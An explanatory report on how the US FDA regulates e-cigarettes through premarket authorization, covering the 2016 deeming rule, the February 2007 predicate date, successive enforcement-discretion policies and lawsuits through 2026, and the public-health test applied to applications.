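# FDA premarket authorization of e-cigarettes as a test of product-approval regulation

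## What does US law require before an e-cigarette may be sold?

An e-cigarette is a battery-powered device that heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into an aerosol that the user inhales. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also reviews medicines, regulates e-cigarettes as tobacco products. Since August 2016 a company has needed a written order from the FDA before it may lawfully sell one. The earliest such order listed in the FDA's *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders* is from October 2021, for a device called Vuse Solo. By July 2026 the FDA had authorized 45 e-cigarettes, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened a lawsuit by health organizations against the agency. Yet shops sold e-cigarettes throughout the five years before the first order, and they still sell unauthorized ones across the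 country.

A rule of this kind is called approval regulation. It bars a company from selling or deploying a product until a regulator has judged the evidence and approved it. Governments also have milder tools. Under notification, a company tells the regulator what it is selling but need not wait for an answer. Product standards set limits, on an ingredient or a battery for instance, and anyone who meets them may sell. Liability lets a company sell without approval but makes it pay if a court later finds that the product did harm. US tobacco law also uses notification and standards, since manufacturers must register their factories and list their ingredients, and the FDA may write product standards. While nobody yet knows how harmful a product is, approval regulation keeps it off the market, whereas notification and liability allow it to be sold, as do standards if none covers the hazard.

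### How e-cigarettes became tobacco products

Congress gave the FDA general power over tobacco only in 2009. The agency had claimed that power in 1996, when it issued regulations that treated nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected the claim in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*. The FDA may approve a drug or device only if it is safe and effective for its intended use, and the agency had found tobacco products dangerous, so it would have had to ban cigarettes if they counted as drug-delivery devices. Congress had passed six statutes on tobacco since 1965, and the Court concluded that Congress had not meant to ban cigarettes.

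The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 filled the gap with a separate body of law for tobacco. It applied immediately to cigarettes, cigarette tobacco, roll-your-own tobacco and smokeless tobacco, but not to e-cigarettes, which had begun to appear on the US market only in the mid-2000s. The FDA could extend the Act to any other product made or derived from tobacco by issuing a regulation "deeming" the product subject to it. In 2022, Congress expanded the definition of a tobacco product to cover nicotine from any source.

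The FDA first tried to regulate e-cigarettes under its existing authority over drugs and medical devices. In April 2009, two months before the Tobacco Control Act became law, it refused entry to a shipment of e-cigarettes imported by NJOY (legally named Sottera) because they appeared to be unapproved drug-device combinations. NJOY joined a suit by another importer, Smoking Everywhere. The importers won a preliminary injunction from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Smoking Everywhere, Inc. v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2010), and the FDA appealed.

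The main question on appeal was how broadly *Brown & Williamson* applied. The FDA argued that the Supreme Court had excluded from drug law only products on which Congress had already legislated, such as cigarettes and smokeless tobacco, and that an e-cigarette was neither. Judge Williams (2010), writing for the appeals court in *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration*, rejected this argument. He wrote that the Supreme Court had relied on the FDA's own decades-old position that it had no authority over tobacco sold without medical claims, and that this position had never distinguished one tobacco product from another. In 1987 the FDA had warned the maker of the Favor Smokeless Cigarette, a small tube of nicotine solution, that it was selling an unapproved drug. Williams gave this counterexample little weight because no court had ever tested the FDA's claim and nobody had raised it in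 *Brown & Williamson*. An e-cigarette sold for "smoking pleasure", as NJOY said its product was, therefore fell under the Tobacco Control Act, but one sold as a treatment, for example to help people quit smoking, would still be a drug.

After *Sottera*, e-cigarettes did not have to pass the test for medicines or, for the time being, any other federal premarket test, because drug law did not cover them and tobacco law would not until the FDA deemed them subject to it. Williams had reasoned that an injunction would do the public little harm because the agency had "unquestioned" authority under the new Act to deal with any danger. The agency took almost five and a half years to use that authority, and sales grew quickly in the meantime. By 2015, e-cigarettes had overtaken cigarettes as the nicotine product of choice among American high school students, according to the Congressional Research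 Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025).

### The deeming rule

*Deeming Tobacco Products To Be Subject to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2016), usually called the deeming rule, extended the FDA's tobacco authority to every product that met the statutory definition, except accessories. The FDA published the final rule on May 10, 2016, and it took effect on August 8. It covered cigars, pipe tobacco, waterpipe tobacco and e-cigarettes, which the FDA calls electronic nicotine delivery systems. It also covered their components, such as bottles of e-liquid, atomizers, batteries and the software that controls the heating. A vape shop that mixed its own liquids became a manufacturer and took on a manufacturer's duties.

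Several of those duties were unrelated to approval. The FDA banned sales to anyone under 18, restricted vending machines and required a warning that nicotine is addictive. Manufacturers had to register and disclose ingredients. They could no longer hand out free samples, and they needed permission to advertise a product as less harmful. Critics objected most to the premarket requirement, because it decided whether a product could stay on sale.

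The FDA argued for review because e-cigarettes posed known harms and because much about them was still unknown. Nicotine is highly addictive, addiction often begins in adolescence, and the agency cited research suggesting lasting effects on the young brain. It held that it needed regulation partly to learn how harmful e-cigarettes were. Review would let the FDA follow changes in design and stop more addictive versions before they spread, and would make manufacturers control what went into each bottle. The agency also expected the need for approval to give companies a reason to build products that were less dangerous or easier to give up.

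The FDA accepted that e-cigarette flavors might help some adults move away from cigarettes, but found that they also led young people to start vaping. It promised a limited period of enforcement discretion, during which it would not act against products already on sale, even though they remained illegal, so that companies could prepare their applications. Without that promise, the whole US e-cigarette industry would have faced enforcement from the day the rule took effect.

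### Three routes to market, two of them closed

The requirement is in a statute that the FDA had no part in writing. *Section 910 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, as posted by the FDA, defines a "new tobacco product" as one that no company was selling commercially on the US market "as of" February 15, 2007, or one that a company has modified since. Any change in design, components, ingredients or the amount of nicotine counts as a modification. A manufacturer that sells one liquid in ten flavors and three strengths therefore has to account for thirty products, which helps explain why the FDA received applications for more than six million products.

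Congress provided three ways to bring a new tobacco product to market:

- The premarket tobacco product application, or premarket application, is open to any product. The company must show that marketing it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", a test that weighs the effects on users and nonusers together.
- A substantial equivalence report compares the new product with an older one, the predicate. The FDA must find either that the two have the same characteristics or that their differences do not "raise different questions of public health".
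- An exemption request covers small changes to a tobacco product already lawfully on sale, where a company adds or removes an additive or alters its quantity.

Substantial equivalence is the natural choice for a cigarette company, which can compare a new cigarette with any cigarette on the market in early 2007 and argue that little has changed. E-cigarette makers had no valid predicate to compare their products with, because a predicate must have been on the market on the 2007 date, or the FDA must already have found it equivalent to a product that was.

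Two loopholes looked possible in 2016, but both would have been hard to use. The first was to name a conventional cigarette as the predicate, which was possible in principle because the FDA did not rule out comparisons across categories. But the statutory list of characteristics includes materials, design, composition and heating source, and an e-cigarette differs from a cigarette in all of them, so it is hard to see how a company could have shown that its product raised no new questions. The second was to name an early e-cigarette. The FDA had found that some e-cigarettes made in 2006 were on the US market in early 2007, and it had identified one that might have been on sale on February 15 itself. It invited anyone with proof to submit it, but manufacturers remained responsible for proving that a predicate was valid. Even with proof, a company would have had to argue that its current device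 was similar enough to a first-generation one.

Every e-cigarette that the FDA has authorized came through a premarket application rather than either of the other two routes, as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids notes. Those authorizations do not make approval easier for later entrants, because a premarket application order does not turn a product into a predicate. The exemption has also been of little use, because e-cigarette makers had no established lawful product to modify in 2016, and a new e-cigarette seldom differs from an old one only in the amount of an additive.

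### Where February 15, 2007 came from

The cut-off date of February 15, 2007 has no connection with e-cigarettes. It very probably comes from the tobacco bill, which members of both parties reintroduced in the House and the Senate that day, according to *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, an analysis for Congress (Redhead and Burrows, 2007). Lawmakers often tie such a date to a bill's introduction so that companies cannot rush products onto the market while the bill is pending. For cigarettes in 2009, the cut-off was a little over two years in the past. By the time the deeming rule took effect, it was nine and a half years in the past, and nearly the entire e-cigarette industry had developed after it. NJOY, one of the earliest American sellers, had started importing only in 2007.

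Cigarettes already on sale on the date needed no review, then or later. The FDA calls them pre-existing products. They must comply with the rest of the Act, but a company may go on selling them indefinitely as long as it does not change them. (In 2016 the agency insisted that a product must have been on the market on the very day; it now reads the phrase "as of" to mean on or before it.)

Congress also provided a transition period for newer cigarettes. A product launched after the cut-off but within 21 months of the Act's passage could stay on sale if its maker filed a substantial equivalence report by March 22, 2011, unless the FDA found against it. In *FDA Starting to Regulate Tobacco*, by the North Carolina radio station WUNC, a spokesman for the cigarette company R.J. Reynolds said the firm had already submitted applications. E-cigarettes could not use this transition because the 21 months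 ran from the Act's passage, not from the day a product came under it. When the FDA extended the Act to e-cigarettes in 2016, the filing deadline had passed five years earlier, and the agency could offer a transition only through its own enforcement discretion.

### The attempts to move the date

The FDA argued in its proposed rule that it had no authority to move the date, as CSP Daily News reported in *Did House Committee Just Save Vaping*, and the statute supports that view. Congress wrote February 15, 2007 into the definition of a new tobacco product, for all tobacco products, and section 910 gives the agency no power to change it. Critics thought the FDA could have chosen a later date itself. In *Cole and Bishop Introduce The FDA Deeming Authority Clarification Act of 2017* (2017), the Office of Rep. Tom Cole faulted the agency for not "using its flexibility" to spare existing products.

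The remaining route was Congress, where Tom Cole, a Republican from Oklahoma, and Sanford Bishop, a Democrat from Georgia, proposed an amendment to the bill that funds the FDA. The House Appropriations Committee adopted it by 31 votes to 19 on April 19, 2016, three weeks before the agency published the final rule. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Agriculture and Rural Development Appropriations Bill* would have denied the FDA money to apply the 2007 date to newly deemed products, without rewriting the Tobacco Control Act. The effective date of the deeming rule would have applied instead. At least one Democrat who had opposed an earlier version in committee the year before, Henry Cuellar of Texas, voted in favor. NACS's *House Committee Votes To Save E-cigarettes* reports that he cited additional protections in the new text.

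As an analysis in the National Law Review explained, the change would have let every nicotine e-cigarette on sale when the rule took effect stay on the market without a premarket application, though the rest of the Act would still have applied. Those products would also have become predicates, so later e-cigarettes could have entered the market by showing substantial equivalence to them. Only products unlike anything on sale in 2016 would have needed premarket applications.

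The amendment did not become law. In February 2017 Cole and Bishop introduced a separate bill that would have set a later date, added licensing and advertising rules for vapor products, and required the FDA to write safety standards for their batteries. In effect, they offered product standards in place of approval. Supporters also pressed for the amendment in the fiscal 2018 spending bill, as a letter in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Joins Coalition Letter Urging Congress to Rein in FDA Overreach* shows. Congress passed none of these proposals, and the 2007 date still stands.

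### Did the rule protect the more harmful product?

Cole objected partly on grounds of fairness, arguing that "new regulations should apply to products moving forward, and not retroactively". In a letter published by the R Street Institute (2017), a free-market think tank, a coalition of the rule's opponents called it "retroactive pre-approval" and predicted the loss of tens of thousands of jobs. "Retroactive" is a little strong, since the FDA penalized nobody for earlier sales. But companies had built businesses on products that were lawful when launched, and the rule made it unlawful to keep selling them without an order that none of the companies had.

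The charge about health was more serious. Cole's office said that the FDA was making it harder to bring vapor products to market than cigarettes, and cited a report by Public Health England, then a British government health agency, which had estimated that vaping was 95% less harmful than smoking. Cole was right about the legal asymmetry, since a cigarette brand from 2006 needs no permission, while a 2015 e-cigarette needs an order backed by scientific evidence. Limited tests had also found far lower levels of toxins in certain e-cigarettes than in cigarette smoke, so a smoker who switched completely could plausibly expect to be better off. A predicate date separates products by age, and the older products in this market were the ones known to kill great numbers of their users.

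Two points weaken the charge but do not refute it. First, the 95% figure compares the harm to a person who vapes with the harm to a person who smokes. It excludes teenagers who take up nicotine but would never have smoked, and Congress told the FDA to count them. Second, Congress created the asymmetry. The FDA could decide whether and when to deem e-cigarettes subject to the law, but once it did, the 2007 date applied. The FDA did control how hard an application would be and how long a decision would take, and both would affect smokers looking for an alternative.

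### An application, step by step

Before a company may sell an e-cigarette, Section 910 requires it to submit to the FDA full reports of every investigation into the product's health risks that the company knows of or should know of, including any that bear on whether the product is less risky than other tobacco products. The company must also describe the components and ingredients, explain how the product works and how it is made, and supply the proposed labels and any samples the FDA asks for.

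The file goes to the Center for Tobacco Products, the part of the FDA that handles tobacco. Under a regulation that took effect in November 2021, it passes through three reviews there before a decision:

1. **Acceptance.** Staff check that the application is complete on its face and in the right format. They do not assess the science, and they may turn the application away for a formatting fault.
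2. **Filing.** Staff look for enough information to make a full review possible, including studies of health risks and material on how the product would affect both users and nonusers. If that is missing, the FDA refuses to file the application.
3. **Scientific review.** The agency now judges the evidence itself. It may refer the application to an outside committee of scientific advisers. The statute prefers well-controlled investigations, clinical ones among them, where they are appropriate, but it lets the FDA rely on other valid scientific evidence.
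4. **Decision.** The FDA issues a marketing granted order or a marketing denial order.

Congress requires the FDA to deny an application if the company has not shown that the product is appropriate for the protection of the public health, if its manufacturing falls short of federal requirements, if its labeling is false or misleading, or if the product fails to meet an applicable standard without good reason. The public health requirement is the most demanding, and its wording puts the burden on the applicant. The FDA can refuse for "a lack of a showing" without proving that the device is harmful. When it refuses, it is supposed to tell the company, as far as practicable, how to fix the application.

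When the FDA grants an order, it may restrict the product's sale and require records and reports. It may later withdraw the order if the product no longer meets the public health test, and it may suspend sales if the product threatens serious harm beyond what tobacco products ordinarily cause.

The FDA must decide on an application "in no event later than 180 days" after receiving it. In 2016 the agency said that this period begins when it has received a complete application. If the FDA misses the deadline, the company still may not sell the product. Congress set the opposite default for cigarettes launched between 2007 and 2011, which stayed on the market until the FDA objected.

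Under the Act, an e-cigarette sold without an order is "adulterated", whatever it contains. The government may seize it and ask a court for an injunction. The FDA warns of administrative, civil and criminal enforcement against distributors and shops as well as manufacturers. But the agency must first decide to act against a particular product. Until it does, a company that ignores the law loses nothing, while one that obeys it loses sales every day it waits for an order.

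The FDA has repeatedly announced in advance that it would hold back enforcement. On May 8, 2026, it said that it generally would not prioritize action against e-cigarettes whose applications it had accepted and filed. For flavors other than tobacco, the agency must also have found that the application includes the data needed to judge the product. Filing had been a check on whether an application was fit to review, but it now gives a product considerable protection from enforcement before the FDA has judged the science. That July, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other plaintiffs asked a federal court in Maryland to strike down the policy, arguing that it replaces review before sale with review after sale.

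## How did unauthorized e-cigarettes stay on sale for years?

In the deeming rule, the FDA promised enforcement discretion only for e-cigarettes already on the market on August 8, 2016, the day the rule took effect. Over the next four years, the FDA changed the application deadline twice, and a federal judge changed it twice.

Each timetable set a deadline for companies to apply and a period during which they could keep selling while the FDA reviewed their applications.

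| Who set it, and when | Deadline to apply | Tolerated sale after applying | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, deeming rule, May 2016 | August 8, 2018 | One more year | Companies needed time to prepare applications |
| FDA, May 2017 | November 8, 2018 | One more year | New officials wanted time to study a rule that companies were fighting in court |
| FDA, guidance of August 2017 | August 2022 (2021 for cigars and other products that burn) | Until the FDA decided | The FDA wanted to encourage alternatives to cigarettes and to write clearer rules for applications |
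| Federal court in Maryland, July 2019 | May 12, 2020 | Up to one year from the application | The court had struck down the 2017 guidance |
| The same court, April 2020 | September 9, 2020 | Up to one year from the application | The FDA asked for 120 more days because of the pandemic |

The FDA's August 2017 guidance changed the date and also removed the limit on how long the agency would tolerate sales of unauthorized e-cigarettes. The FDA had set that limit fifteen months earlier because open-ended discretion "could put youth and young adults at risk", in words quoted in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' 2026 complaint. Without the limit, a slow review kept an applicant's product on sale, whereas under the statute it would have kept the product off the market.

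### American Academy of Pediatrics v. FDA

The American Academy of Pediatrics, other health organizations and several pediatricians sued the FDA over the guidance in 2018. They had to overcome *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to act against a violation, because the agency has to choose where to spend its staff and money. The Court left room for an exception where an agency's general policy is so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its duty under the statute.

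In May 2019 Judge Paul Grimm ruled that the guidance was unlawful. Congress had required FDA review before sale, but the agency was letting companies make, advertise and sell unreviewed products for "five years or longer". Grimm called this a form of postmarket review and held that the FDA had no power to substitute it for the review that Congress required. He also found that the guidance in effect amended the law's premarket provisions, so the FDA should first have published a proposal and taken public comments.

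After striking down the guidance, Grimm still had to decide what should happen to the products already on sale. In July 2019 he gave companies ten months to apply, and he let those that met the deadline keep selling for up to one year after applying while the FDA reviewed their applications.

That remedy complicates the same health groups' current argument that the Act does not let the FDA authorize the sale of a product without a marketing order "for even a single day". The court order they won in 2019 left such products on sale for up to 26 months, counting the pandemic extension. A court that is ending an unlawful policy has more latitude than an agency that is starting one. Still, the court order suggests that a grace period with a fixed end is easier to defend than one that lasts until the agency decides.

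### The 2020 priorities: flavored cartridges first

The FDA had begun to retreat before Grimm ruled. In March 2019 Scott Gottlieb, the commissioner who had issued the 2017 guidance, acknowledged an "epidemic-level rise in youth e-cigarette use", and the agency proposed to withdraw its protection from most flavored products. This time it asked for comments and received more than 15,000. The final guidance, which the FDA issued in 2020 and revised that April, ran to 52 pages and gave priority to enforcement against three groups:

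- flavored e-cigarettes that use a replaceable cartridge, other than tobacco and menthol;
- any e-cigarette whose maker was doing too little to keep it from minors;
- any e-cigarette aimed at minors, or marketed in a way likely to attract them.

In 2019 the FDA had planned to leave mint cartridges out of its enforcement priorities as well, but the final policy included them. The policy focused on cartridges because students had overwhelmingly preferred them in a 2019 national survey. Disposables and refillable tanks in the same flavors were just as illegal but were a lower enforcement priority, and young users switched to flavored disposables, as the FDA later recognized.

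### After the year ran out

The court's year of protection ended on September 9, 2021, for companies that applied on the last possible day, before the FDA had authorized any e-cigarette. Those companies were then open to enforcement, but the government still had to bring a case to force their products off the market. In October 2022 the Justice Department, acting for the FDA, sued six e-cigarette companies, according to the Tobacco Law Blog. Companies with pending applications seem to have faced less risk of enforcement. Regulatory Oversight's *New FDA Guidance Clarifies Enforcement Discretion Policy for Certain ENDS* (2026), a law-firm analysis, reviewed the FDA's complaints seeking civil fines and found none that appeared to involve a product with a pending application.

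The FDA said it had no authority to adopt this as a policy. In 2022 an e-cigarette trade association asked it to let makers of certain synthetic-nicotine liquids keep selling them until it had decided on their applications. The FDA refused in February 2023, replying that permitting the sale of products that companies cannot legally sell was "outside of its statutory authority" and citing Grimm's decision against the agency.

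The FDA's actions also became stricter. In September 2025 it announced the seizure of more than 2.1 million e-cigarette products. According to Regulatory Oversight, these purportedly included some with applications pending since the 2020 deadline. That fall the agency took down a webpage that listed products whose makers had applied on time. When R.J. Reynolds's vapor company announced in 2025 that it would start selling an e-cigarette called Vuse One while its application was pending, the FDA wrote to remind it that this would be illegal.

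As late as March 2026, Bret Koplow, acting director of the Center for Tobacco Products, told a conference that a pending application did not justify selling a product. When asked whether the agency would publish a list of products with pending applications, he objected that the list could help sell products that had not undergone "any type of scientific review".

### The guidance of May 8, 2026

Seven weeks later the FDA announced such a list. The FDA's *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026) covers e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches, small sachets placed between lip and gum. Under this policy, the FDA leaves an e-cigarette alone if it has a pending application, dated November 4, 2021 or later, that has passed the acceptance and filing checks. For flavors other than tobacco, the application must also have been found to include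 the necessary data. A company that wants to change an authorized product qualifies once the FDA has accepted its supplemental application and held it for more than 180 days.

An application that the FDA has refused to accept or file does not count, as Hogan Lovells' *FDA establishes enforcement priorities policy for unauthorized ENDS and nicotine pouch products* points out. The finding on flavors is weaker than a scientific judgment, because the FDA has to find only that the data are there, without yet deciding whether they show a benefit.

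Oddly, the November 2021 date means that a company that was selling a product in 2016, applied by September 2020 and is still waiting does not qualify based on that application, while a company that designed a product in 2024 and then applied may qualify. National Law Review's *FDA’s New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance* (2026) confirms that meeting an earlier deadline gives no safe harbor. The older policies helped an existing market adjust to a new rule, whereas this one also lets companies launch new products.

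The FDA may still prioritize enforcement against a product with features presumed to appeal to minors, such as a cartoon-like character or a shape that resembles a toy, phone or game console. It will also consider unusual dangers, such as high nicotine content, fire risk, reports of serious adverse effects and packaging that a child can open.

To get a product on the public list, a manufacturer whose application is in scientific review asks the FDA to include it, and the agency adds and removes products on a rolling basis. The list did not yet exist in late May, according to Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026), and in July the plaintiffs who sued over the guidance still described it as something the FDA would publish.

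The products are still illegal. The FDA wrote that all new tobacco products on the market without authorization "are illegally marketed products", and said it could still act against any of them case by case. It added that qualifying does not affect a product's chances of authorization. The list therefore gives retailers the names of products that the FDA considers illegal but does not generally plan to pursue.

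### Too few resources, or no authority?

The FDA's main reason was that it lacks the resources to pursue every unauthorized product. If it stops pursuing companies that have submitted serious data, it can concentrate on those that have not.

The FDA had authorized 48 e-cigarette products by late August 2026, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Authorizes Three Juul2 Products* (2026), while some estimates cited by the Associated Press put disposables from China at 80% of US sales. Jonathan Foulds, a tobacco-addiction specialist at Penn State University, in effect answered the agency's critics by saying it was common sense to "focus on the worst actors". Robyn Gougelet, a vice president of the e-cigarette company Juul, argued that flavored products were on sale anyway and that the real choice was between regulated and smuggled ones.

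But a shortage of investigators does not explain why the FDA published the names of products it meant to spare. It could have ranked its targets without doing so. Publication matters to a chain store that would not otherwise stock an illegal product. Regulatory Oversight judged that the guidance "provides a measure of 'cover'" in practice, and the plaintiffs quote that phrase in their complaint. They also point out that the FDA never claimed the favored products were less dangerous than the rest. It sorted products mainly by how complete their applications were.

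Tobacco Reporter's *The FDA’s evolving approach to youth-risk mitigation* (2026), an article that promotes a regulatory consultancy, counted 65 warning letters so far that year, against more than 200 at the same stage of 2025. This drop in enforcement before the guidance is little help in judging how real the shortage was, because a lack of either staff or will could have caused it.

It is also unclear who wanted the policy. Two staff members, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that some officials responsible for enforcing the vaping rules had no part in the changes and learned of them only the night before publication. Officials then spent hours in meetings working out how to apply the memo. However, the first page of the guidance lists three offices of the Center for Tobacco Products as having prepared it, including the enforcement office. These accounts can both be true if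 a few people drafted the text and their superiors or colleagues did not see it. A spokesperson for the health department defended the policy but did not say where it came from.

The timing adds to the suspicion of political pressure. According to *With commissioner under pressure, FDA opens door to flavored vapes*, a New York Times story in The Spokesman-Review, the announcement came hours after President Trump reportedly approved a plan to fire the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, who had resisted flavored products. Trump later said he knew of no such plan, and Makary resigned within days. Reynolds and Altria, the tobacco companies best placed to benefit, have given heavily to Trump's political causes. This does not prove that they obtained the policy, but it makes the resource explanation harder to take at face value, especially because the FDA had told an industry petitioner three years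 earlier that the law forbade something very similar.

### Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids v. FDA

On July 14, 2026, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the American Academy of Pediatrics, five other organizations, a pediatrician and a mother of three sued in the Maryland court that had decided the 2019 case. They argue mainly that the FDA has again replaced premarket review with postmarket review, that it gave no adequate reason for abandoning its earlier position, and that it skipped the public comment the law required.

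Their case on the first point is strong because the FDA had read the 2019 decision the same way. The new guidance is narrower than the old one because it requires an application that has passed filing, but it also covers products that nobody sold in 2016. Like the old one, it has no end date. The government can answer that it is still free to act against any product, and that a district judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same court.

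The plaintiffs overstate their case when they say that the FDA gave no rationale for withdrawing the 2020 guidance. The agency explained in a footnote that patterns of youth use had changed since it singled out cartridges, and that two-thirds of the students who vaped in 2025 mostly used disposables. That is a fair reason to stop focusing on cartridges, but it doesn't justify dropping flavors as a priority, and the FDA gave no other reason for doing so.

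The plaintiffs must also show that the guidance harms them. The organizations say they will have to spend money on new research and teaching materials, but the Supreme Court narrowed this theory of harm in 2024 in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. The pediatrician and the mother, who has two sons addicted to flavored vapes, may therefore matter more to the case than the large organizations do.

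Manufacturers now want to defend the policy alongside the government. Capriel (2026), in *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*, reported on October 1 that the maker of Naked 100, a brand of flavored e-liquid, had told the court that a reversal could push its products off shelves. On October 7, Curley (2026), in *Vape Group, Makers Want In On FDA E-Cig Enforcement Suit*, reported a similar request from an industry group and two manufacturers. The press had reported no ruling on the policy itself by then. The requests are awkward for the FDA because its guidance "does not establish any rights for any person", but if losing the policy would take products off shelves, it works rather like the permission the plaintiffs say it is.

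### Were the products already on sale the cause?

When lawmakers require approval for products already on sale, the dispute may shift from whether each product deserves approval to how long the regulator will tolerate it without approval. The history of e-cigarettes up to 2021 fits this pattern well. The FDA could neither review the whole market nor remove it in a day. It could only offer companies a delay in enforcement, so the lawsuits were about that delay.

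Congress can avoid some of this by writing the transition rules into the statute. It did so in 2009 for newer cigarettes, so their makers did not depend on the FDA choosing not to enforce the law. It did so again in 2022 for synthetic nicotine, giving makers 30 days to apply and banning sales without an FDA order after July 13 of that year, even if an application was pending. The trade association still petitioned for enforcement discretion a month before that date, but the statutory deadline gave the FDA firmer ground for refusing.

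The rule explains much less of what happened after 2021. Vuse One was a new product, and the 2026 guidance covers products that companies have not yet launched. The products of 2016 were not the whole problem, because the dispute continued after the court's one-year limit expired. It continued because reviews were slow and enforcement reached few sellers. An approval rule that applied only to future products could have the same problems.

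Some of the disputes were about the FDA's rules rather than its discretion. In August 2026, a federal appeals court told the FDA to rethink how it had denied flavored products (Konnath, 2026, *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*). An Altria subsidiary has challenged the FDA's rule on premarket applications itself. *Vape Cos. FDA Suit On Hold As Agency Reviews Policy* (Capriel, 2026) reported in October that a Texas court had paused that case while the agency works on a replacement.

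Several states have built the federal grace periods into their own law. Under a 2024 North Carolina statute, shops may sell only e-cigarettes listed in a state directory, which accepts products that the FDA has authorized and those whose makers applied by specified federal deadlines. A federal appeals court refused to block the law, Tobacco Reporter's *Fourth Circuit Upholds N.C. Vape Product Directory Law* (2026) reported in November 2026. Pennsylvania has enforced a similar law since October 19, with penalties of up to $1,500 per product per day, according to Tobacco Reporter's *PA Can Enforce Vape Directory Law During Appeal* (2026). An e-cigarette can now meet North Carolina's conditions for sale because its maker applied to the FDA in 2020, yet still be illegal under federal law because the FDA has never authorized it. Koplow had called state laws that permit such sales inconsistent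 with federal law.

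## How does the FDA decide that an e-cigarette protects public health?

Before it authorizes an e-cigarette, the FDA must find that marketing it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Section 910 requires the agency to weigh the risks and benefits to the population as a whole, including people who do not use tobacco. It must consider whether the product would make current users of tobacco products more or less likely to stop, and nonusers more or less likely to start. The FDA can therefore authorize a product that harms everyone who uses it if it draws enough smokers away from something worse, and can reject one far less toxic than a cigarette if most of the people who take it up never smoked.

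The statute leaves much of this test open to interpretation. It does not mention age in describing these likelihoods, and because it defines e-cigarettes as tobacco products, a smoker who switches to vaping has not stopped using tobacco products. The FDA explained its interpretation in a draft guidance, *Flavored Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems (ENDS) Premarket Applications* (2026). It counts both switching completely and smoking much less as benefits. Among nonusers, it is most concerned about young people, because most tobacco use begins before adulthood. Applicants must show a net benefit, and the greater a product's known risks, the more benefit they must show.

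### The evidence in an application

In February 2026 the FDA held a roundtable with manufacturers about what an application should contain. *PMTA* (Walters, 2026) opens a set of slides in which the agency's scientists go through the evidence one discipline at a time.

E-cigarettes are too new for long-term studies of cancer in people who vape, so toxicologists estimate the risk from the hazardous chemicals in the liquid, those that form when it heats up, and those that leach out of the device. For each chemical, they divide a user's daily exposure by a reference value for its potency, then add up the results. The median estimate for e-cigarettes that the FDA has authorized is 264 extra cancers per 100,000 lifetime users, against 19,954 for a standard research cigarette. In a hypothetical example, the heated liquid in two devices carries the same risk of 8 per 100,000. The total stays at 8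 for the device with good plastic and harmless flavorings but reaches 1,108 for the one with cheap plastic and hazardous flavorings. These figures depend on strong assumptions. If a company has not measured how much of a chemical reaches the aerosol, the FDA assumes that all of it does, so a high estimate may partly reflect missing data.

**Abuse liability** is a product's potential to cause addiction. In a typical study, the same people use the new e-cigarette and their usual cigarette on separate visits, while researchers measure how quickly nicotine rises in their blood and ask about cravings. A device that delivers nicotine as well as a cigarette can addict a nonsmoker, but one that delivers little nicotine is unlikely to replace cigarettes.

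In a switching study, the company gives smokers its product, or follows smokers who buy it, and counts how many give up cigarettes. The standard length for such trials is six months. The FDA accepts shorter ones, though less than four weeks of complete switching may not count as robust evidence. The FDA also checks how the company counts people who drop out, for example whether it assumes they went back to smoking.

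Data on youth vaping come mainly from national surveys. In 2024, 87.6% of students who vaped used a flavor other than tobacco. Fruit was the most common at 62.8%, followed by candy and dessert flavors at 33.3%. Menthol was used by 15.1% and tobacco flavor by 8.5%.

An applicant's marketing plan describes where the company will advertise and how it will keep the product from minors. The FDA doubts that such promises are enough for flavored products. Advertising limits reduce a product's appeal but don't stop anyone from using it. Most young people who use e-cigarettes get them from friends and acquaintances, and many online shops only ask buyers to confirm their own age.

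A lead reviewer then brings together the findings, such as the toxicologists' verbal rating of how a product's risk compares with that of others. A slide in Walters shows risks and benefits on either side of the decision, with market conditions as a further consideration, all without weights. The FDA has no fixed formula for combining a cancer estimate, a quit rate and a survey of teenagers into a decision.

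### A worked example, with invented numbers

Suppose that a mango e-cigarette leads 10,000 smokers to switch completely and that each gains 5 years of life, for a total of 50,000 life-years. Suppose also that it attracts 40,000 new young users, who lose half a year each, for a total of 20,000 life-years. The net gain is 30,000 life-years, so the FDA should authorize the product.

If 9,000 of those smokers would have switched just as readily to a tobacco-flavored e-cigarette, the mango flavor accounts for only 1,000 of the switches, which is few enough to reverse the conclusion.

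| | Counting every switcher | Counting only switchers a tobacco flavor would not win |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers who switch | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Life-years gained, at 5 each | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| New young users | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Life-years lost, at 0.5 each | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Balance | +30,000 | −15,000 |

Both columns describe the same product and the same users. They differ only in the comparator, the alternative against which the FDA measures the benefit. Under the stricter comparison, the mango product would need to attract 4,000 smokers whom a tobacco flavor would not, four times as many as it does, to break even.

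The FDA uses the stricter count for flavored products, including menthol. It reasons that a tobacco-flavored product may give smokers the same help with less risk to young people, so a flavored product must provide an extra benefit to justify its extra risk. Companies challenged this requirement in court, and the Supreme Court largely sided with the FDA in 2025. The statute's wording gives the FDA some support. It refers to an increased or decreased likelihood of quitting, which can be judged only by comparison with a market without the product, and that market already includes authorized tobacco-flavored e-cigarettes.

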